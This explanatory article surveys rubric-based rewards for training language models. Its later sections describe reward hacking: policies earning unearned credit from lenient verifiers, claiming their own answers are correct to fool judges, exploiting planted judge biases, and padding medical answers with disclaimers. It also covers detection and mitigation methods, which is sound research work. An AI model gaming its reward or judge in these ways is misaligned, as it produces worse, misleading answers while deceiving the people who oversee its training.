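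The model-written rubrics scored 1.1 points higher than the physicians' rubrics, but the difference is probably noise. In a separate comparison, Gunjal and colleagues report 37.2% for what appears to be the same set-up as the 35.9% run. The labels and the Pitfalls had little benefit in that comparison. Removing the labels raised the score to 38.8%, and removing the Pitfalls left it unchanged. Using only the Essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so a broad set of criteria may matter more than precise weights.

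HealthBench is also a favourable test for this method, because it scores answers with rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. The policy may therefore have learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but harder to attribute to the judge, because the questions are multiple-choice.

Rubrics helped the weakest judge most. When Qwen-7B-Instruct was the judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% with direct rating. With the 14-billion-parameter version, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%. A stronger judge may already have learned much of what the rubric contains, but that would not explain why rubrics still added 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

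### Criteria that a judge can apply

A criterion such as "gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why ice floats" requires the judge to know the right explanation. The criterion "explains that water expands when it freezes because of hydrogen bonding" supplies that knowledge. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) try to write the second kind of criterion, but argue that this is impossible for many prompts. Good answers to "explain machine learning", for example, could cover so many different things that any precise list of criteria would penalize some of them.

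Zhang and colleagues' solution is to rewrite the prompts. A model asked only to make a prompt more specific tends to invent a guideline or document for the question to refer to, and the rubric then tests whether the policy refuses to answer. To avoid this, the researchers had four strong models answer the original prompt and extracted the main points from their answers. Another model then wrote a realistic scenario in which one or two of those points form the core of the right answer. To write the rubric, a model compared a strong model's response with the policy's own and turned what the policy had missed into criteria. The researchers kept only prompts on which the policy's pass rate was between 20% and 50%, so that its responses would usually receive different rewards.

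They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 of these prompts. Its score on the hard prompts in Arena-Hard rose from 71.0 to 76.5, while rubric training on the original prompts lowered it to 68.6. On PLawBench, a test of legal reasoning in Chinese, its score rose from 54.0 to 62.8, compared with 56.4 for rubric training on the originals. The PLawBench results come from single runs. Strict instruction-following on IFEval fell slightly, from 84.0 to 82.3.

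This improves the reward partly by making the task less open-ended. A rewritten prompt must have a definite core answer, so it is closer to the questions that a model verifier can grade. The legal results suggest that the skill carries over to broader questions, but the method provides no reward for prompts that must stay broad, such as a request for a poem.

Another weakness is that a model writing a rubric from memory can include only what it already knows. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) have an agent search for facts, requirements and common errors over several rounds. A model then turns the findings into yes-or-no criteria. All criteria count equally, so the reward is the share that the response meets.

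An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 prompts with rubrics from GPT-5 scored 73.7 on ResearchQA and 43.0 on DeepResearchBench, two tests of research tasks. The best competing models of similar size scored 3.8 and 3.2 points lower, although some had trained on at least 16 times as many examples. The competing models also differed in their starting models and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rubrics.

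The policy can also research and write its own rubrics. Mei and colleagues found that after one round of training this way, the policy did better on expert reasoning tests than when trained with GPT-5's rubrics, but worse on research tasks. Two more rounds on the same 1,000 prompts closed much of the gap on research tasks and gave the best overall results. The reasoning tests have fixed answers, so the gains on them do not depend on a judge that shares the policy's biases.

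### Making some failures decisive

A program could check both the wrong bicarbonate dose and the arithmetic behind it if something first found the numbers in the response. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works this way for questions about images. For each criterion that a program can check, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response, such as a time or a number, and the program compares it with the target. The extracting model never sees the target, so it cannot copy the right value from it. A judge scores each remaining criterion 0, 0.5 or 1.

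The system also gives a response a reward of 0 if it fails any Essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Under this rule, the response with the wrong dose would get 0 instead of 0.81.

A strict rule like this loses some of the partial credit that makes rubrics useful. If all the responses in a group fail an Essential criterion, they all get 0 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, whereas the weighted sum would have reinforced the better attempts. A developer has to decide whether learning from partly right answers is worth sometimes rewarding a response with a serious error. The best choice probably depends on the task, and may be different for writing a story than for writing a prescription.

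Yu and colleagues also use a program to spread out scores within each group when they are too close together. For example, a transcription of a long text may get a similarity score above 0.9 whether it contains one mistake or ten. If three responses score 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96, and all are above the pass mark, the program changes their scores to 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If all three are below the pass mark, it spreads their scores between 0 and 0.5, so that the best response in a bad group does not receive full credit.

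Across 15 benchmarks, the method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than RLVR that rewarded only the final answer, depending on the training data. Most of the tasks have a checkable final answer, so the gain measures the benefit of adding criteria to an answer check. It is weak evidence about advice or essays, where nearly all of the reward would have to come from the judge.

### Judges that reason before they score

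A judge can write out its reasons before it gives a score, much as a policy writes a chain of thought before its answer. Developers can also train such a judge with reinforcement learning, because its verdicts can be checked once someone has labelled the right ones. Yu and colleagues had several frontier models grade the same responses and used the median grade for each criterion as the label. Their judge was rewarded for matching these labels and for formatting its output correctly, but not for its written reasons. It reached 95.0% accuracy on held-out criteria. Since its training labels came from other models, it learned to reproduce their typical grades, including any mistakes they share.

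Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, doubt that training a judge is a good idea. They describe recent judges, including DeepSeek's 2025 general reward model (DeepSeek-GRM), that write a rationale and can use extra computation to improve their verdicts. They argue that such judges learn from noisy preferences and pick up shortcuts in the data, and that training can weaken the judges' general ability to evaluate. A written rationale does not solve this, in their view, because the standards behind it remain hidden in the model's parameters.

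Jia and colleagues put the judge's standards into a text called a meta-rubric instead of training the judge. The text explains how to write criteria, which ones to prioritize and which failures are unacceptable. A separate model edits it by adding, deleting or changing principles, and the system keeps the versions that agree best with about 2,000 human preferences. Specialists can also correct the text for their field. The text is easier to inspect than a trained judge's parameters, but the result still depends on how the judge interprets it.

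### Comparing responses with each other

A judge that scores one response at a time has to use its scale consistently, and it may give two good responses the same score. If it reads both together, it only has to decide which is better and can focus on where they differ. Comparison therefore helps most when the responses are all fairly good and the criteria are matters of degree.

Jia and colleagues take this further by writing new criteria for each pair. Their judge first lists the differences between two responses and then uses the meta-rubric to write weighted criteria about those differences. For each criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, it gives a verdict $v_k$ from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better). The score for the pair is

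$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose legal memo A cites an extra relevant case, while memo B gives clearer advice. The judge might assign a weight of 3 to legal support, 2 to clarity and 1 to tone. If the judge rates A slightly better than B on support (+1), much worse on clarity (−2) and equal on tone (0), A's weighted average is (3 − 4 + 0)/6, or about −0.17, so B scores slightly higher. Programs separately check requirements such as length and format.

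Comparing every pair takes a lot of compute, since a group of 16 responses contains 120 pairs. Jia and colleagues instead pick one response at random as an anchor and compare the other 15 with it. This shortcut comes from Writing-Zero, an earlier method by an overlapping team. But because the judge writes new criteria for each pair, two responses can be scored against the anchor under different standards. GRPO then treats those scores as if they were on the same scale, which brings back some of the inconsistency that pairwise comparison was supposed to remove.

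*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compares every pair of responses on the same criteria. For each criterion, a response's reward is the share of the other responses it beats. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. This can work because a model may recognize a better story more reliably than it can write one.

The researchers give a formula for how much this ability is worth. Suppose two responses to a prompt differ in quality by $\mu$ on average, and the judge picks the better one with probability $q$, regardless of the size of the difference. Using the judge to choose between them then raises expected quality over a single response by

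$$\mu\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the two responses differ in quality by 0.2 on average and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gain is 0.04. Motwani and colleagues show that, under idealized conditions, a small training update improves the policy in proportion to this gain. The gain is zero if the responses are equally good or the judge does no better than chance, and negative if the judge usually prefers the worse response.

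In their fiction experiments with Qwen3-4B, switching from absolute scores to comparisons raised the win rate against the starting model from 57.5% to 69.6%. GPT-5.2, as the outside judge, evaluated each pair of stories seven times. The difference is large, but each test used only 40 pairs.

Comparison can also give different rewards to equally good responses. If a judge ranks eight stories consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7, ..., 1, whether the stories vary greatly or are nearly identical. This is useful when the judge can detect small improvements. But when the stories are equally good, the rewards are just as far apart, and they train the policy on the judge's arbitrary preferences. Absolute scores would tie more often, and the policy would correctly learn nothing from a tie.

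### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric can become much less useful during training. Once every response meets a criterion, that criterion no longer separates good responses from bad ones. The policy may also develop faults that the rubric does not mention, and it can learn to exploit the gaps in a fixed rubric.

One solution is to add criteria as training goes on. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods from 2025. OnlineRubrics draws new criteria from comparisons between responses, and DR Tulu, which trains models for research tasks, adds criteria based on what the current policy writes.

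Motwani and colleagues instead use a curriculum that introduces the criteria one at a time. For fiction, they add a new criterion every 100 steps and give it half of the total weight, while the earlier ones share the other half equally. With four criteria active, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and each of the others has 1/6. They chose this interval after training models on single criteria. Performance on the trained criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

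The comparisons helped mainly with fiction, and the curriculum helped mainly with HealthBench. In fiction, adding the curriculum to comparisons raised the win rate from 69.6% to 73.9%, a small gain for a test of this size. On HealthBench, training on all the criteria at once with absolute scores improved performance by 8.3%. Introducing the criteria one at a time raised the gain to 13.4%, and adding comparisons raised it only to 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that comparing responses adds little on HealthBench because criteria such as whether a response lists a treatment's side effects are easy enough to score individually. Criteria for fiction, such as whether a story has a clear plot, are more a matter of degree.

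Human readers confirmed part of the fiction result. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model to the starting model 70.5% of the time. They did not judge a model trained on absolute scores, so the evidence for the curriculum and for using comparisons instead of absolute scores still comes from automated judges. The order of the criteria may also matter, since the win rate on another creative-writing benchmark ranged from 51.4% to 72.1% across three random orders.

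The HealthBench experiment complicates Gunjal and colleagues' conclusion that effective training needs a separate rubric for each prompt. Their generic rubric did worse than prompt-specific ones, but it had only four broad criteria, such as being correct and concise. Motwani and colleagues used the same 13 criteria for every prompt and did slightly better than with prompt-specific rubrics (14.6% against 13.5%). However, they based these criteria on HealthBench's rubrics, so the list already reflected what the test measures. A developer in a new field would have to find out what matters there before writing a list that good.

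Comparing every pair of responses on every criterion also takes a lot of compute. A group of eight responses has 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 verdicts per prompt, while rating each response once against the whole rubric requires eight.

When no response meets a criterion, the policy has no successful example to learn from. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experience is the Best Teacher*, show the policy its best failed response with the criteria it missed and ask for revisions. They then train on both the original responses and the best revision. On 500 HealthBench questions, attempts with this feedback succeeded more often than the same number of attempts without it. The policy still has to learn to write the better response without the feedback, since users will not list the missing criteria.

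Li and colleagues argue that changing the criteria is not enough. Every five training steps, a model in their system reviews recent responses and their rewards, and may propose changes to the criteria, to how the judge scores them, or to how the scores combine. For example, the model might replace a graded score for factual support with a fixed penalty for invented statistics. The system tests each proposal on the same set of recent responses and keeps the current reward if no proposal improves on it.

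They also compared several methods using the same starting model (Qwen3-4B), training prompts and 27-billion-parameter judge. The scores below are averages from three other judges, on a 100-point scale:

| Reward | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| One fixed rubric for the whole task | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt (Gunjal and colleagues) | 56.5 | 60.0 |
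| Criteria added during training (DR Tulu) | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Criteria for each pair (Jia and colleagues) | 56.4 | 58.6 |
| Whole reward revised during training (Li and colleagues) | 57.0 | 65.7 |

On writing tasks, models trained with the four earlier kinds of rubric scored within 0.4 points of each other and only slightly above the starting model. On role-play, all four scored slightly below it. Jia and colleagues' method reportedly leads four benchmarks that test how well a judge predicts preferences, so good performance on those benchmarks does not guarantee a good reward for training.

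Li and colleagues designed the winning method, and the other methods might have done better if their own inventors had tuned them. But a control experiment in the paper supports changing the reward during training. A new model trained with the final version of the reward from the start scored 60.6 on role-play, about the same as the starting model. The intermediate versions therefore seem to have mattered, perhaps because each one addressed faults the policy had at that stage.

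### What companies report

Much of this research comes from companies, and some have tested rubric rewards on their own products. Zhang, Feng and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, trained a shopping assistant on 3,000 synthetic requests and tested it on 200 conversations. With rewards that a program could check, 38.7% of its replies reached the pass mark for helpfulness. General criteria such as safety and factual accuracy raised this to 47.8%, and criteria written for each request raised it to 65.0%.

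The request-specific criteria also led the assistant to recommend the same product more than once and to make up product IDs. Adding the general criteria back largely fixed these problems, but the share of helpful replies fell slightly, to 63.4%. The test is not public and a language model graded the replies, so the figures do not show whether customers found the assistant more useful.

Jia and colleagues, who work mainly on Alibaba's Qwen applications, report consistent gains on public benchmarks and the company's internal tests after replacing an ordinary reward model with their rubric system. They also emphasize that when the judge makes a mistake in a particular field, staff can edit the written principles without retraining it. Yu and colleagues at Huawei use rubrics to combine training stages that developers often run separately. A single training run can then include both tasks that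 a program can check fully and tasks that it can check only in part, with a judge grading the rest.

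## How models learn to exploit rubric rewards

A policy can earn a high rubric score without writing a good answer if the verifier credits the answer with meeting a criterion it doesn't meet, or if the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

### Measuring the verifier's errors

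At Scale AI, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They did two runs per subject. The verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used as their judge, in one run and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model, in the other. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's responses to a fixed set of test prompts. The panel's grades did not affect training. The verifier and the panel graded the same responses with the same rubrics, so any gap between their scores came from how they applied the criteria.

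GPT-4o-mini was the weaker verifier mainly because it was too generous. Judged by the panel's majority verdict, it wrongly credited 19.8% of the criteria on the starting model's science responses and wrongly rejected 4.4%. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 5.5%.

The exploitation rate measures how much of the policy's new credit is false. For each criterion with weight $w$, let $N$ be 1 if the verifier credits it now but did not 25 steps earlier, and let $J$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. Then

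$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two members reject does not count, so the estimate is conservative.

With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical prompts with the weak verifier, as it had for the smaller policy.

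The rise in the rate is more informative than its level, because a lenient, inconsistent verifier will give some new false credit even if the policy stays the same. The rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer while errors continue at the same pace. Whatever the cause, most of the new reward late in the weak-verifier runs was unearned.

Training with the weak verifier still improved the policy. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's score kept rising. On HealthBench, which a different model graded, the policy rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% at step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 31.9% and stayed close to that score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. These scores support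 that view for the first few hundred steps but not for longer training.

The panel also makes grading errors. On separate sets of medical and science responses that experts had graded, its members reached a macro F1 of 0.79 to 0.81, compared with 0.75 to 0.76 for the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and 0.80 for the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. The panel is therefore somewhat better than the weak verifier on ordinary responses and no better than the strong one. Its main advantage in this experiment is that the policy was not trained to maximize its scores.

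### What the verifier gets wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort all 53,447 false credits by cause, which gave three types of roughly equal size. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. These invented examples show how a response could get credit for each type of error:

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the response says |
|---|---|---|---|
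| The response meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | Says that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and suggests paracetamol instead | The combination raises the risk of bleeding |
| The verifier credits something unstated | 34.6% | Tells the user to ask a doctor before taking ibuprofen | Warfarin interacts with many common drugs |
| The response has the right topic but not the claim | 29.4% | Says that black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding | People on warfarin should look after their digestion |

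The grading instructions already required the verifier to reject a criterion unless the response met every part of it, so clearer instructions may not help much. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy got more and more credit for the same kinds of vagueness, apparently without discovering new ways to exploit the verifier.

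Some policies learn the cruder trick of praising their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that first imitated responses a teacher had written to satisfy the rubric, then went through reinforcement learning on science questions. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for claiming to be correct or to meet the requirements. After noticing this pattern, the researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged responses with an added instruction to give no credit for such claims alone, and the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second policy began with on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's guidance on responses that the model writes itself. The search flagged only 1.7% of that policy's responses, and regrading lowered its score by 0.005.

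### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when a policy begins to exploit them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added known biases to the reward. They added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a response contained a chosen feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following prompts and on HealthBench, with one bias per run.

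The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. Self-praise did the most damage on HealthBench, where the trained policy scored 36.1%, compared with 47.4% after training without a bonus and 42.8% before training. The lexical and tone biases cancelled most of the benefit of training but left the policy slightly above its starting score.

The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run. Wang and colleagues link the timing to how often the feature accompanied good work in the first 60 steps. They measured this with an odds ratio, which is 1 when the feature is equally common in successful and unsuccessful responses. For self-praise, the ratio was between 0.5 and 0.6, and the policy took more than 450 steps to learn the feature on both datasets. In the three runs with ratios between 0.9 and 1.1, the policy learned the feature within 116 steps. Six runs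 are not many, but the explanation is plausible because training on real quality also makes any feature that correlates with quality more common. Biases towards headings or length, which often accompany good answers, would then appear early.

They also built an agent that searches training logs for exploitation. The agent sees the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late responses, guesses at a shortcut, measures how common it is and estimates when it began. The best version found the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the start were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined each training step in isolation missed three of the six. The comparison included only runs with exploitation, so it does not measure false alarms. Exploitation of a large bonus for a single feature is also probably easier to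 detect than exploitation of a judge's natural biases.

### When the rubric is incomplete

In the medical run with the strong verifier, most of the new credit survived the panel's check. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel models compare the trained policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The ratings that they gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost:

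| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubrics encouraged longer responses because 90.2% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

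Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Nine each require a particular point, and the tenth requires that the response contain no false statements. A response that covers five of the nine points with no false statements scores 6/10. If the policy adds a paragraph that covers two more points but includes a false statement, the score rises to 7/10. The policy therefore learns to add the paragraph, even though the verifier has applied every criterion correctly.

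The comparison without the rubric was also biased, because its instructions told the judges to score a response with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter and fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness also counted false claims instead of measuring their share. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more inclusion criteria made more claims and more false claims, but the share of false claims was no higher. The trained policy may therefore have lost partly because it made more claims, not because a larger share of them were false. The extra false claims still matter, since a patient could act on one, but different instructions might have produced a weaker preference for the starting model.

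The evidence that lopsided rubrics caused the decline is only correlational, because nobody trained a policy on rebalanced rubrics. Each training configuration was also run only once, and no people compared the answers.

The result still matters for earlier work on rubrics, much of which relies on HealthBench. When the same policy answered HealthBench questions, its score rose from 21.2% to 30.8%, while its overall rating without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. A model can therefore score higher on HealthBench while giving slightly worse answers. Rubric training does not always make responses worse, since human readers clearly preferred the fiction of Motwani and colleagues' trained model.

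### Rubrics that reward a false answer

A model that writes a rubric can also build a mistake into it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looked for such mistakes using questions that require a definite conclusion when the supplied documents do not support one. One task is to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection, so an honest response has to explain that no figure can be derived. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, because it treated the lack of trials as zero probability. A response that answered 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest one scored 36.

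In the test, a model writes a rubric from the question and documents. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes a response designed to score well, and Claude Haiku 4.5 grades this response and an honest one against the rubric. Finally, Opus 5 checks whether its own response breaks the task's rules about which claims the evidence allows. The rubric counts as exploited if that response breaks the rules and scores at least as high as the honest one.

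Across 150 tasks, this happened to 8% of the rubrics from Opus 5, the best of eleven models, and 26% of those from the worst. Opus 5 also served as attacker and checker. On 45 of the hardest tasks, asking the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Opus 5. Rubrics based on the tasks' own rules were never exploited, so better criteria can solve the problem when their author knows what an honest answer looks like.

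The percentages depend heavily on which model decides whether a response broke the rules. Qin and colleagues changed only that model, keeping one set of 45 rubrics, responses and scores fixed. The rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with a GPT model. The attacker could also read the rubric, while a policy in training sees only its scores. The test therefore measures weaknesses that a policy might find, not how often policies find them in training.

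### Making the verifier harder to exploit

A stronger verifier has the largest measured effect on false credit, and it also limits the damage to overall quality. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, judges rated overall quality without a rubric. Their ratings fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science when GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, but by only 0.95 and 0.31 when GPT-OSS-120B replaced it. The judges still preferred the starting model in all four runs.

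Cost is the main obstacle to using a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of its stronger judge at 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini. Cheaper ways to grade also have drawbacks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that checking many criteria in one call saves computation but loses accuracy, and that majority voting over repeated verdicts helps less with each extra vote. A better judge may also fail to prevent exploitation. *Checking the Checkers* describes policies trained with judges that reason before scoring, whose responses also fooled the separate "gold" judge meant to reveal exploitation.

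Rubric Dropout keeps the cheap verifier but ignores a random 30–50% of the criteria when computing the reward at each training step. A policy that earns credit for organization by opening every answer with a summary then gets that credit only some of the time. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The method needs no extra verifier calls because the verifier already grades every criterion in one call.

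If the algorithm drops each criterion with probability $f$, a response's average lead over its group keeps the same proportions, but the lead becomes noisier. With $\delta_k$ as the response's lead on criterion $k$, the variance of this noise is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

With $f = 0.5$, a lead of 4 weighted points on a single criterion has a variance of 0.25 × 16 = 4, while a lead of 1 point on each of four criteria has a variance of 0.25 × 4 = 1. Dropout should therefore slow learning that depends on a single criterion more than learning that improves the whole answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

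They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and tested it on other benchmarks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. These are the stronger judge's scores, in percent:

| Test | Dropout | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

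Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping the ordinary ResearchQA run at its best point would give a policy that scores 67.5, about 10 points above the later average with dropout, so dropout is most useful when nobody can tell where that point is. Each condition had one run, and 50% dropout did not help a 1.7-billion-parameter model on HealthBench-Hard.

Dropping rubric criteria at random works less well when several of them ask for nearly the same thing. If three criteria repeat one requirement, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes the requirement entirely only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, which further improved the scores given by the stronger judge.

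### Knowing when to stop

Finding the best stopping point normally requires a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs only the policy and the rubrics, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write ten responses to each of 300 test prompts, and calculate how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric:

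$$\Delta = \text{average}\,\big[\,\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\,\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If $\ell$ is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written when it sees the rubric. If the gap stops shrinking while the verifier's score keeps rising, the policy is probably gaining from the verifier's errors.

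In all four main runs, the gap had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. GPT-4o-mini's own score peaked at or near the end of training, so it didn't show when the panel's score began to fall. The practical benefit of using the gap was modest. For three sizes of policy trained on medical prompts, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the verifier's peak.

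The signal works because the starting model could already meet most of the criteria when it saw them. When the medical rubric was in its prompt, the panel gave its answers 0.75, about twice the best score of the policy trained with the weak verifier. But the gap uses responses written to the rubric as the target, so it cannot detect flaws in the rubric itself. In the strong-verifier medical run, judges without the rubric preferred the starting model's answers, yet the gap kept closing until the end of training, so a developer relying on it would have continued training.

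### Repairing the rubric

When a rubric is incomplete, the rubric itself has to be revised. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this before training by attacking each rubric repeatedly. One model writes a response that gets full marks but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad response loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. For example, the original rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the response names Paris. A response that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the revision adds a criterion about location.

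On nine sets of response pairs, the repaired rubrics gave the better response the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. This gain depended on the bad responses, since accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing a response.

The improvement in trained policies was smaller. After training on 2,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 32.4% for the best competing rubrics. Yang, Zhang and colleagues regard their lead after corrections for length and style as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The method needs up to seven rounds of model calls per prompt, but only has to run once for each. If the judge that confirms defects makes a mistake, that mistake can end up in the rubric.

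Negative criteria, which penalize specific faults, address the lopsided weights more directly. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest them as a next step but did not train a policy with them. Writing them takes extra work, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) automates with a model. The model reads groups of responses with their scores, looks for faults that the high-scoring ones share, such as padding or formulaic openings, and turns each fault into a penalty. The method is designed for preference reward models, but rubric scores need such penalties too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) keeps the existing criteria but changes how they combine. It groups them into dimensions and requires all the criteria in a dimension to be met together, so an easy point cannot make up for a missing one in the same dimension.

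No list of penalties can cover every way an answer might be wrong, padded or misleading. A general criterion against false statements covers more, but it works only if the verifier can tell what is true and the criterion has enough weight. In the ten-criterion example, it would have to outweigh two ordinary criteria combined for the false paragraph to lower the score. The verifier's mistakes on that criterion would then distort the score more too.

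## How single reasoning steps are scored

Rubrics and judges usually grade a response as a whole, so the policy doesn't learn which part made it good or bad. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step instead. Training a PRM requires step labels. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), these mostly come from human annotators or from sampling many completions of a partial solution.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

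Credit assignment means working out which parts of a response caused its result. Suppose a policy writes a 6,000-token solution in which one wrong division leads to a wrong answer. If other responses in the group are right, GRPO makes every token of this one less likely, including those in hundreds of correct lines. If the policy makes the same mistake in another response but later corrects it, GRPO makes every token of that response more likely, including the mistake.

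Long responses weaken the signal further. The version of GRPO in Yang and colleagues' survey divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so with the same advantage, a token in a 6,000-token response has a sixth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response.

Outcome rewards still work because useful steps appear more often in successful responses, but the effect of one step can take many samples to detect. Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. With $n$ responses that contain the step and $n$ that don't, the measured difference has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.5/n}$, so it takes about 800 responses of each kind for a 5-point difference to be twice its standard error. An accurate step score would give the same information after one response. It would also help when every response in a group fails, because outcome rewards then provide no training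 signal.

### Labels from people

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI had people check solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. The labelers saw the problem and its final answer, and marked each step of the solution positive, negative or neutral (for example, valid but misleading), stopping at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

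The PRM learned to predict these labels. A solution's score is the product of its steps' probabilities of being right, so a solution with steps at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 scores 0.38. To test the PRM, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. The highest-scoring solution was right for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM's picks were right 72.9% of the time. On the same questions, an outcome reward model, which learns only whether whole solutions are right, reached 63.8%, and a majority vote reached 61.3%.

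These tests used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions. The researchers never used the PRM to train the model that wrote those solutions, so the result doesn't show how reliable the PRM's scores would be if a policy were learning to raise them.

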